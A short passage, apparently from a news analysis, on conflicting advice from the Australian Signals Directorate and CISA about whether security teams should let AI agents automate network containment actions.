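The existing advice also conflicts. In May the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including CISA, told organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Cutting an intruder off from a company's network is rarely low-risk or non-sensitive. In July the Australian agency said agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, and in December CISA called for faster containment. A security team following all this advice has to decide for itself which containment actions are harmless enough to automate.
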